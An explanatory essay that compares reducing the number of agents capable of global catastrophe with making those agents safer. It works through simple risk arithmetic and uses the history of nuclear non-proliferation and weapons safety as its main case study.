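# Fewer agents or better agents: two strategies for lowering catastrophic risk

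## The two strategies and the arithmetic behind them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of these risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, are natural, but the ones that most worry researchers in the field require someone to act, for example by launching missiles, releasing a virus or running an experiment that goes wrong. An agent is any person, group, state or machine that can choose its own actions. The risk of such a catastrophe depends on how many agents can cause it and how likely each of them is to do so. People can therefore try to lower the risk by having fewer such agents or better ones.

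Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophes and their prevention, covered both strategies in *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (2016), a short post on the discussion site LessWrong. He concluded that the most plausible ways to lower existential risk ("x-risk") were to reduce the number of agents and to raise their intelligence and "morality" (his quotation marks).

Turchin based this on how dangerous technology spreads. At first no agent could end civilization, and then the superpowers could. As the technology spreads further, the agents become smaller and more numerous, until millions of people have biotechnology laboratories at home. Turchin expected the sequence to end with a single agent, a superintelligent AI. Before then, while there are many agents, he wrote that "only the number of agents with risky tech will matter", whatever their motives. He similarly wrote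 in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) that as technology gets cheaper and more dangerous, the number of actors grows and it becomes harder to keep dangerous tools away from dangerous people. The 2016 post doesn't include the calculation needed to support its claim that motives stop mattering.

### Tools and agents, terror and error

Turchin built on the work of Émile Torres, a philosopher who at the time published as Phil Torres. Torres complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had hardly looked at who might use them. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) defined a tool as any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends, and an agent as any entity, whatever its material, that can choose its own actions. A catastrophe requires both a tool and an agent. IEET (2016), the institute that publishes the journal, announced the paper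 with the analogy that someone with a gun to their head will want to know what kind of gun it is, but also what the person holding it is after.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, gives the fuller version of the better-known thought experiment, which compares two worlds. World A is full of weapons that could destroy everything, and virtually every citizen has access to them. World B has only one such weapon, which a quarter of the population can access. B is much safer judged by the weapons alone, but if pacifists lived in A and psychopaths in B, most people would rather live in A.

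The two worlds are also dangerous in different ways. Torres expects the main worry among the pacifists to be "error", a catastrophe that an agent causes by accident, and among the psychopaths to be "terror", one that an agent causes on purpose. The terms are older than Torres's paper, and Jones (2023), in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, traces them to the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*. *Global Justice and Global Catastrophic Risk* (CSER, 2020), the description of a panel at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, credits Rees with a strong case that error is at least as troubling as terror.

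Who would do it on purpose? Torres lists five types of agent:

- superintelligent AI
- "idiosyncratic actors", meaning individuals with private grievances, such as school shooters
- ecoterrorists who think the biosphere would be better off without people
- religious terrorists, above all apocalyptic ones
- rogue states

Fewer of these agents would aim at extinction than one might expect. An agent that wants human extinction must be willing to die and want everyone else to die too, and Torres found no notable group that had combined the two. Most states and political terrorists want to rule or change the world, so they need it to exist. Torres worries instead that a rogue state could impose a permanent tyranny, or misjudge how many missiles it can fire without causing a nuclear winter.

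Error requires no such motive, so many more agents are capable of it. Torres points out that highly regulated government laboratories have had a significant number of accidents. There is little reason to expect hobbyists to do better.

Turchin's map extended the list to superpowers, which he blamed for most of the global risks of the twentieth century, to corporations, and to agents who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail, possibly with good intentions. It also includes people who work on preventing catastrophe, because they might give terrorists ideas or cause a small disaster to prevent a large one. He then coloured the agents by what each still lacks. Superpowers and "arrogant scientists" already have the means. He gives the Islamic State and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as examples of agents with the will but not the means. Both are odd choices, since Torres notes that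 the movement rejects violence and that the Islamic State wants to control territory that a global catastrophe would ruin. The remaining colours are for value systems that nobody holds yet and for agents who would become dangerous only with future technology, such as children who tinker with genes.

The arithmetic counts only holders, meaning agents that could cause a given catastrophe by their own decision or mistake. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates what risky agents aim at from why they aim at it, and distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. A group that could set off a global war might have no means of causing extinction, so the number of holders for one catastrophe is a poor guide to the number for another.

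### The formula

Let N be the number of holders, and let p be the chance that any one of them causes the catastrophe in a given period. Suppose that the holders are independent, meaning that one holder's conduct tells nothing about another's. Each then gets through the period without causing the catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with that probability multiplied by itself N times. What is left over is the risk:

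risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Torres imagines an Earth with ten billion people, 500 of whom have access to a "doomsday button". None of the 500 wants to cause harm, but each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing the button by accident. The chance that nobody presses it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%, which leaves a 99.3% risk of total destruction within ten years.

The table starts from Torres's case and then cuts one factor at a time. The rows after the first are illustrations calculated from the formula.

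| Holders (N) | Chance per holder per decade (p) | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 250 | 1% | 91.9% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.002% | 1% |

Halving either factor lowers the risk only a little. With 500 holders at 1%, the expected number of button presses per decade is five. Halving either factor lowers that to two and a half, and a single press is enough to cause the catastrophe. To bring the risk down to 1%, people would have to cut the number of holders about 500-fold or make each holder about 500 times safer. The two columns are nearly interchangeable because, as long as p is small, the risk depends almost entirely on the product N × p. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer fewer agents to better ones. The choice depends on which factor people can actually cut further, and what they would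 have to give up to do so.

A tenfold cut in p lowers risk as much as a tenfold cut in N, however large N has become, so Turchin's claim that only the number will matter is wrong if taken literally. He does have a point if p stays roughly where it is, because N then accounts for nearly all of the change in risk. N can grow from a few governments to millions of people, a change of five or six orders of magnitude, and nobody has a way of making people a hundred thousand times more careful to match. In the sentence after that claim, Turchin also addressed p, proposing that if people cannot control the technology, they could try to control the agents, or at least their "medium" (that is, average) mood.

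The formula also implies that making advanced technologies widely available would be dangerous even in Torres's peaceful world A, although Torres wrote that it would not matter much if humanity could create a population like that one. If ten billion people lived in world A, each with a weapon that could end everything, keeping the risk to 1% per decade would require a p of about one in a trillion per decade. Gentleness alone could not make p that low, because gentle people also make mistakes, such as dropping a vial. Torres partly concedes this a few lines later, writing that a peaceful population might not improve the odds of surviving errors, since moral character seems unrelated to avoiding them.

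### Adding time

Risk per decade is an awkward measure once it is close to 100%, and for policy it may be more natural to ask how long a civilization can expect to last. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos 2019, first posted in 2017) models this lifetime using the same two quantities: the number of entities that could end civilization (E) and the chance per year that any given one of them does (P).

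If neither quantity changes, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^(N × t). For small p this is very close to e^(−N × p × t), which falls to one half when t equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.7, divided by N × p. So

median survival ≈ 0.7 / (N × p) years

where p is now a yearly chance. Halving N doubles the median, and so does halving p. That is a fairer picture of what a modest improvement buys than a fall from 99% to 92%, though in Torres's world of 500 buttons it is still not much. By Sotos's formula that world has a median survival of about 1.4 years, and halving either factor would stretch it to 2.8 (again an illustration).

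To get a rough sense of how large N might become, Sotos used PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. He counted about 1.56 million people who had written papers on genetic techniques, of whom about 180,000 had written five or more. These counts are a rough guide to how many people might have the skill if technology made the remaining steps easy. The people counted are not holders in the sense defined above, because writing five papers on genetics does not give anyone the power to end civilization.

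A much more modest case from Sotos has 10,000 holders, each with a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization. Even so, the risk reaches 1% within about 10 years, and the median survival is roughly 700 years. To illustrate how this changes with more holders, the same p would give a median of a little under 40 years for 180,000 holders and between four and five years for 1.56 million. Sotos's own estimate for human civilization is a median of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology.

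The weakest input is p. Sotos could base N on a count, though an imperfect one, but there is no record of how often people with the power to end civilization have used it. Any value for p is therefore a guess, and any error in it produces a proportionate error in the median. The model also holds N and p constant over time. If N grows as Turchin expects, a median calculated from today's N is too long. If defences such as vaccines improve, some people lose the power to end civilization, and the median is too short.

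Sotos was partly interested in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is so little sign of alien civilizations when the universe seems to have room for many. Before him, Joshua Cooper argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that any community that builds computers good enough for space travel will almost immediately use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone. Sotos's model adds a rate of extinction. Half of a set of civilizations is gone after one median survival time, half of the remainder after another, and only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 median survival times. To explain the missing aliens, the model must assume that every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it spreads to other stars, and keeps running the same risk all the while. Applying the model to one planet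 over one century requires much weaker assumptions.

### Holders who differ

So far every holder has had the same p. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that 499 of the 500 would never press the button and one certainly will. The average p is then 0.2%, a fifth of the figure in Torres's example. Using that average in the formula gives a risk of 63%, but the true risk is 100%, and improving the other 499 would not lower it.

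That case is extreme, but a milder version is probably more realistic. Suppose one holder in a thousand has a 10% chance per decade of causing the catastrophe and the rest have a chance of one in a million. Almost all of the danger comes from the rare bad holders, so a programme that halved p for everybody else would lower the expected number of catastrophes by only about half a percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the small share of people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Such a programme would most need to reach this group and might well miss it.

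This weakens Turchin's suggestion about the average mood. The average still enters the sum, but a few people largely determine it, and they may be the least likely to sign up for ethical education. It also changes the strategy of fewer agents, because it now matters who loses access. Taking access away from a random half of the 500 holders has a one-half chance of removing the certain button-presser. If anyone could identify that person in advance, removing them alone would eliminate the whole risk, which even removing 499 holders at random would not guarantee. Torres hoped that advances in psychology or surveillance might one day allow such identification. That is a lot to hope for, and it doesn't address the risk from people who are well-meaning but careless.

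### Holders who fail together

The other big assumption is independence. It fails whenever something common to all the holders makes them dangerous or safe, such as a flaw in equipment they all bought, a mistaken theory they all learned, or a political crisis that puts them all under strain. As an example of the last kind, Torres describes climate change and biodiversity loss as "context risks" that make wars, ecoterrorism and apocalyptic movements more likely at the same time.

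To see how much this matters, keep Torres's 500 holders and keep the average p at 1%, but suppose that nobody knows the true value. With equal odds, either p is zero for all of them or it is 2% for all of them. If it is zero, everyone survives. If it is 2%, survival is next to impossible. The overall chance of surviving the decade is therefore about 50%, against less than 1% for independent holders with the same average. (This case, too, is an illustration.)

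In this case, reducing the number of holders achieves very little unless the cut is drastic. Going from 500 holders to 250 raises the chance of survival from 50.0% to 50.3%. With 50 holders it is 68%, and it reaches 99% only with a single holder. Work on the common cause is much more effective. Raising the probability that p is zero from one half to three quarters would increase the chance of survival to 75% with all 500 holders still in place.

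Correlated holders still pose a risk, but it is concentrated in one large gamble instead of spread across many small ones. The formula for independent holders can therefore be badly misleading about which strategy would help. The choice between fewer agents and better ones depends partly on whether the agents tend to fail one at a time or all at once.

### What "number", "morality" and "intelligence" can mean

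The three words in Turchin's proposal are looser than the formula makes them look.

"Fewer agents" here means fewer holders of dangerous technologies, not fewer people. Turchin wanted to reduce their number by keeping dangerous technologies and dangerous actors apart. He also considered depopulation. In *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2014), a chart he kept revising until 2017, he noted that it could save resources and make control simpler, but he listed it under "bad plans". His 2018 article also places it there, among plans that would cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one.

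Requiring several holders to act together also lowers N, without removing any of them. If Torres's 500 people are sorted into 250 pairs, and a button works only if both partners press it in the same decade, then each pair has a one in ten thousand chance of setting it off per decade, provided the partners' mistakes are independent. The total risk per decade drops from 99.3% to about 2.5%. This is a far larger reduction than halving N or p would give, because pairing squares p as well as halving N. But it depends completely on independence, since two partners who trust the same faulty alarm are as dangerous as one person.

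"Morality" is ambiguous in a different way. Torres means empathy, sympathetic concern and a sense of fairness, and more of these would presumably reduce terror. But some people might destroy the world because of their morals. Negative utilitarians think the aim of moral conduct is to minimize suffering, and the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this seems to recommend killing everyone painlessly, since the dead do not suffer. Making such an agent more conscientious would make them more dangerous. So anyone who calls for better agents has to specify which values to strengthen, and people disagree about that.

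The two strategies are not fully symmetrical, because removing a holder's access eliminates the risk from both malice and mistakes, while improving the holder's morals eliminates only the risk from malice. Suppose that nine tenths of the 1% in a version of Torres's example comes from accidents and one tenth from ill will. Perfect morals would then lower the overall risk from 99.3% to 98.9%. To address accidents, Torres suggested adding cognitive enhancement, which means raising people's reasoning, memory or knowledge by biological or other means.

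But greater intelligence could raise the risk as well as lower it. Torres defines intelligence as the ability to acquire the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. By that definition, a more intelligent population contains more people who could build the weapon, so N rises, whether or not intelligence also makes them less accident-prone. Turchin's 2014 chart lists more practical ways to improve humans: rationality training, ethical education and, with a question mark, LSD. By 2018 he was writing about "wisdom", the ability to foresee what new technologies will do, which he thought might serve as an alternative to totalitarian control if it grew faster than technology. Wisdom is closer to what would lower the risk in the formula, because foresight could reduce accidents without adding to anyone's power. But it is harder to measure than IQ, and nobody has a tested method of producing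 it.

### When agents change one another

The formula also assumes that p stays the same when N changes. But holders compete with one another, and they watch, threaten and copy one another, and any of these can change p. Competition can raise p if a laboratory skips safety checks to publish before its rivals. Rivals can also lower p, because a state may hold back if others would retaliate or notice what it was doing.

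Natalie Jones raises a related objection to the whole focus on error and terror. She argues that political, economic and legal systems shape people's incentives and opportunities, so a list of dangerous people leaves out much of what makes them dangerous. The formula also doesn't cover catastrophes that nobody could cause alone, such as climate change. Jones offers this as a complement to the study of agents. Torres has since moved partly towards the same view, proposing to combine the earlier framework with Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", the powerful institutions that produce much of the danger.

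Interaction matters most at the end of Turchin's sequence, where one agent remains. In the table, going from 500 holders to one cuts the risk to 1%, but only because p stays at 1%. A lone holder has no rivals to race against, but it also has no rivals to restrain it and nothing outside itself to learn from. One commenter under Turchin's post called world government one of the biggest existential risks because it would end the competition between countries that shows which policies work. Someone replied that this was a danger but that several states at war could also destroy humanity, and left open which was worse. Torres adds that a demagogue could later capture a world government that began as benevolent. For example, ten independent holders at 1% per decade have a combined risk of 9.6%, so replacing them with a single holder lowers the risk only if that holder's own p stays below 9.6%.

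## Nuclear weapons and the number of states that hold them

The effort to limit how many states hold nuclear weapons is the longest real trial of the "fewer agents" strategy. Only the United States had the bomb in 1945, and nine states have it as of December 2026. Over the same decades, those states also tried to make themselves less likely to use their weapons by accident or without orders, so the case offers evidence on both strategies.

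The number of nuclear states is only a rough measure of N. A state with a few dozen warheads probably couldn't end civilization with them, though it could start a war that drew in states with thousands. If a submarine crew or a base commander can fire a weapon without permission, they are holders too, and N is larger than the number of governments.

### The Baruch Plan

Proposals for international control of nuclear weapons began before the first bomb was built. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, list seven between July 1944 and June 1946, starting with those of the physicist Niels Bohr. The best known is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 on behalf of President Truman.

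Its core came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee and its advisers had written that spring. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, so it alone would have the means to make bombs, and states would have none. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report called for the authority to be at the forefront of nuclear science, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to spot a threat.

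Baruch added two things that the report had deliberately left out. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted fixed penalties for violators and a rule that members could not use their UN veto to escape them. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and demanded that the abolition of atomic weapons come first. Baruch's plan would have left the Soviet Union exposed, because the United States would have kept its bombs while the controls were coming into force. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have been exposed, since it would have scrapped its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. OSTI's *international control* explains that Washington then saw those bombs as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

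The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a contemporary newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet side, concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the programme. To reduce the number of holders to one by agreement, every state has to trust the body that would hold the weapons. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union did not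 even trust each other to get through the transition. If they had, it would have been much less dangerous for both to have bombs.

The only use of nuclear weapons in war came when a single state held them. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki when no other state could retaliate in kind.

### Kennedy's forecast and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1963 Britain and France had the bomb as well. At a news conference that March, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) notes that he then gave a figure as high as 25. Similar forecasts continued for decades. *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Marisa, 1984) cites analysts who expected 20 to 30 new nuclear states by the end of the century. Since then Pakistan and North Korea have acquired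 nuclear weapons, while South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them.

The main legal instrument against the spread of nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), negotiated in 1968 and in force since 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment from the five to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Any member can leave on three months' notice. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years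 later.

It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Hannan, in *How we learned to stop worrying and love the Bomb*, gives most of the credit to American efforts to deter enemies and reassure allies, who had less need of their own bomb if the United States promised to protect them. He is wrong, though, that the other 186 states lack the technology to make warheads. Japan and Germany have had the industry and knowledge for decades and have chosen not to. States that don't want a bomb are also the most willing to sign a treaty against it, so near-universal membership doesn't by itself show that the treaty changed any state's mind. Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline too, because he was pressing for a test ban and had reason to stress the danger.

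Governments have also kept the number of nuclear-armed states down by force. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them against facilities that were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection.

### The treaty in 2026

The latest such strikes have put the treaty under more strain than it has faced in a long time. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from 28 February 2026. IAEA inspectors had been due at a newly declared Iranian site on the day the first attacks began, according to Gokmen's *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. On 12 November the Assembly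 of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty. Iran is still a member and officially says it does not seek a bomb, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

In *How Trump Made the World Go Nuclear*, several experts told The American Conservative that the war had made an Iranian bomb more likely. The magazine opposed the war, but there is a plausible mechanism. An attack can destroy a country's centrifuges while also convincing its government, and others watching, that only a finished bomb would have kept the country safe.

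The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran refused. When the conference president asked for agreement on procedure alone, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The five recognized nuclear states did work together to strip the draft of specific commitments on their own arsenals, according to Flatoff and Kimball.

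*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that those arsenals held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 in a year. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

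Allies of the United States are also reconsidering whether they need nuclear weapons. A survey reported in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) found that most South Koreans want their country to have them. Hannan adds Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Poland and Japan to the states that might decide they need a bomb. The number of nuclear-armed states has stayed at nine since North Korea's first test in 2006, but several of the constraints that kept it there have weakened.

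### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly to more states and argued that this would make war less likely.

Waltz argued that nuclear war would be so destructive, and so obviously so, that any leader will avoid even a small chance of suffering it. A small arsenal is enough to create that chance. Warheads are small and easy to move or hide, and an attacker would have to be certain of destroying all of them, since a single survivor could destroy one of its cities. Nuclear states therefore avoid attacking each other, even with conventional weapons, because a conventional war might escalate. Waltz applied this to unsavoury governments too. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he held that Iraq would be more cautious with a bomb than without one. In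 terms of the risk formula, Waltz denied that p stays the same as N grows, because each holder has more to fear when there are more of them.

Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, replied that states do not make decisions the way Waltz's argument needs them to. Large military organizations handle the weapons, and these have routines, blind spots and interests of their own. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, sets out three conditions that both sides accept for deterrence to hold:

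- Nobody attacks a state while it is still building its arsenal.
- Each state has weapons that would survive a first strike.
- Nobody uses a weapon by accident or without authority.

Waltz thought states had every incentive to meet these conditions and would find it easy. Sagan expected military organizations to fail at all three because officers tend to favour preventive war and because they neglect safety and the protection of their forces when other goals compete.

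Sagan's best evidence came from the United States, which had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would have. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described a night during the Cuban missile crisis when a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. Pilots were already starting down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

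Waltz's side answers that none of these incidents caused a war, and that a state with ten warheads has far fewer alarms, bases and crews that could fail than one with thousands. That is a fair point about accidents, but a small arsenal is also easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Its owner therefore has more reason to keep it ready to fire at the first warning, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

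The strikes on Iran are a failure of the first condition. They suggest that getting from N to N + 1 nuclear states can be more dangerous than Waltz's argument allows, though they don't refute him on deterrence, since Iran had no bomb to deter anyone with. Knopf adds that a government might be foolish to act on Waltz's theory even if it predicts correctly far more often than Sagan's, because one or two wrong predictions could lead to nuclear war.

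### What the formal models add

Adding a tenth nuclear state would create nine new pairs of nuclear states. N states form N × (N − 1) / 2 pairs, so nine states form 36 pairs and twenty form 190. If the danger comes from accidents inside each state, going from nine states to twenty roughly doubles it. If it comes from confrontations between states, the danger could grow about fivefold. That is an upper limit, because most pairs, such as Britain and France, are not rivals.

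In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, as it did in 1945, while a conflict between two nuclear states is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation. On these assumptions, as more states get the bomb, the chance of a conflict going nuclear first rises, then falls, and reaches zero when every state has it.

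The table shows why, using the world's 195 states and counting every pair equally. The figures illustrate the reasoning and do not come from the work discussed.

| Nuclear states | Pairs with two nuclear states | Pairs with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 194 |
| 2 | 1 | 386 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,674 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,500 |
| 98 | 4,753 | 9,506 |
| 186 | 17,205 | 1,674 |
| 195 | 18,915 | 0 |

On these assumptions, risk would keep growing until about half of all states had the bomb, and would return to today's level only when 186 of them did. The model is therefore a very weak argument for letting the bomb spread generally. It is a stronger argument for the selective spread described in the paper's title. If one of two enemies already has the bomb, arming the other removes the most dangerous mixed pair, but the new holder also forms a mixed pair with every unarmed neighbour.

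The conclusion that the world would be safer if every state had nuclear weapons also depends on the risk of war between two nuclear states being close to zero. If that risk were more than about 9% of the risk between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one, a world in which every state was armed would be more dangerous than the present one. A war in which both sides fire nuclear weapons is also likely to be much worse than one in which only one side can.

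Intriligator and Brito (1981), in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, distinguished deliberate war from accidental war. A state considering a nuclear attack must consider retaliation by its victim and also third parties, who might join in or take advantage once it had used part of its arsenal. A new nuclear state can therefore make all the existing ones more reluctant to attack. But it also adds weapons, crews and warning systems that can fail, which raises the risk of accidental war.

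Whether another nuclear state raises or lowers the total risk depends on the size of each effect. Suppose nine states each have the same small yearly chance, one unit, of starting a nuclear war on purpose. A tenth state lowers the total only if it makes each state's chance fall by more than a tenth. If the chance falls by a fifth, which is a generous assumption, deliberate risk drops from nine units to eight. But if each state, including the tenth, also has a one-unit chance of causing a war by accident, accidental risk rises from nine units to ten, and the total stays at eighteen.

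Nobody can measure these quantities, as the economists Brito and Intriligator (1996) later acknowledged in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*. They pointed out that a model has to predict the size of the change in each state's behaviour, not just its direction, and that most models in economics and political science can't. They thought proliferation was most likely to lead to nuclear war through an accident or some other unintended path. Berkowitz (1985), in *Proliferation, Deterrence, and the Likelihood of Nuclear War*, had already concluded that the optimistic and pessimistic arguments are both logical and that each is probably true some of the time.

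### Counting conflicts

Data might show how large these effects are if theory can't. Nuclear states have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers have counted crises, disputes and conventional wars instead.

In *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (2007), Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley used a database of twentieth-century international crises to compare the level of violence with the number of nuclear states involved. Crises with a nuclear participant were more likely to end without violence, and the likelihood of full-scale war kept falling as the number of nuclear participants rose, as Waltz would predict. But the study covers only crises that had already begun, so it doesn't show whether nuclear weapons cause more crises or fewer. If they made crises twice as common and each one half as likely to end in war, the number of wars would stay the same.

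Cause and effect are also hard to separate. States with dangerous enemies are the ones that want nuclear weapons, so nuclear states would appear more prone to conflict even if the weapons changed nothing. Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo tried to correct for this in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009) by first modelling which states acquire nuclear weapons and then estimating the weapons' effects. They found that nuclear weapons increase a state's diplomatic influence without much affecting whether it fights. The correction is reliable only if the first step identifies factors that make a state likely to acquire the weapons but don't otherwise affect its chance of conflict, and such factors are scarce.

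Robert Rauchhaus's 2009 study implied that two nuclear states are some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without the bomb. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged this estimate in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). A standard regression typically produces ratios of that size when one group contains no wars, because no finite number then fits the data best. Using methods better suited to rare events, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs in the likelihood of war. Low-level conflict was more common when only one state in a pair had the bomb, but war was not.

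India and Pakistan fought over Kargil in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and the conflict counts as a war by the usual threshold of a thousand battle deaths. There are so few pairs of nuclear states that including or omitting this one war can change the result of such estimates. A real difference could also exist despite a finding of "no significant difference", because the data are too thin to show it.

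Even a real reduction in conventional war might come with less nuclear stability. Strategists describe a stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will use nuclear weapons may feel safer fighting with conventional ones. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) reports strong evidence that several measures of nuclear stability are associated with a substantially higher probability of conventional conflict. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones, which *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) describes as the first time two nuclear states had done so on a large scale.

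Close calls can also serve as evidence in place of wars. Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated it or might have, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorized detonation. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 historical incidents along 14 routes to nuclear war. These collections are more useful for finding out what goes wrong than for calculating how often, because nobody knows how close each incident came to disaster, and because the United States has published far more about its mistakes than China or Pakistan has.

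### Making each holder more reliable

While diplomats worked to limit the number of nuclear states, engineers and officers worked to lower p. Much of this effort began in the early 1960s. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks, called "permissive action links", are coded devices inside or attached to a weapon that prevent it from arming without the right code.

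Locks like these also lower N inside a state, because a pilot or a base commander who lacks the code is no longer a holder. The military has often disliked them because a lock that stops an unauthorized launch can also stop an authorized one if the people with the codes are dead. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, called this the "always/never" dilemma, since the weapons must always work when the leader orders it and never otherwise. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that they would cause no delay, but the Air Force denies this.

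The US Personnel Reliability Program, which also dates from the early 1960s, screens the people who handle nuclear weapons. It checks their medical and disciplinary records before certifying them and then keeps them under observation. In 1975 the programme covered about 120,000 people and permanently decertified about 5,100, or 4.3%. In 1990 it decertified about 2,000 out of 66,500, or 3%. From 1975 to 1990 it decertified about 66,000 people in total, according to Defense Department figures collected by the economist Lloyd Dumas. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, psychiatric problems, negligence and crimes.

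The figures can be read as evidence for or against the programme. It found tens of thousands of people whom the military judged unfit to be near nuclear weapons, but all of them had passed the initial screening, and many had presumably worked with the weapons for some time before anyone noticed a problem. Nobody knows how much removing them lowered the risk, because most would never have done any harm.

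Because no screening is perfect, the US military also requires at least two qualified people to be present for any work on a nuclear weapon. This rule can greatly lower the risk if the partners fail independently, but sometimes they fail together. In January 2014 the Air Force suspended 92 of the roughly 190 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it. They had all passed the reliability screening, but they worked at a base where commanders expected perfect scores, which screening individuals cannot change.

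A hotline connects two states and can stop a misunderstanding between them from growing, though it doesn't make either government wiser. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Washington in translation, and in 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to install a direct teletype link. They first used it in a crisis during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, to explain their naval movements to each other. India and Pakistan have a telephone line between their heads of military operations, who used it to agree the ceasefire of May 2025. The nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, many more than there are hotlines.

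### Which strategy did the work?

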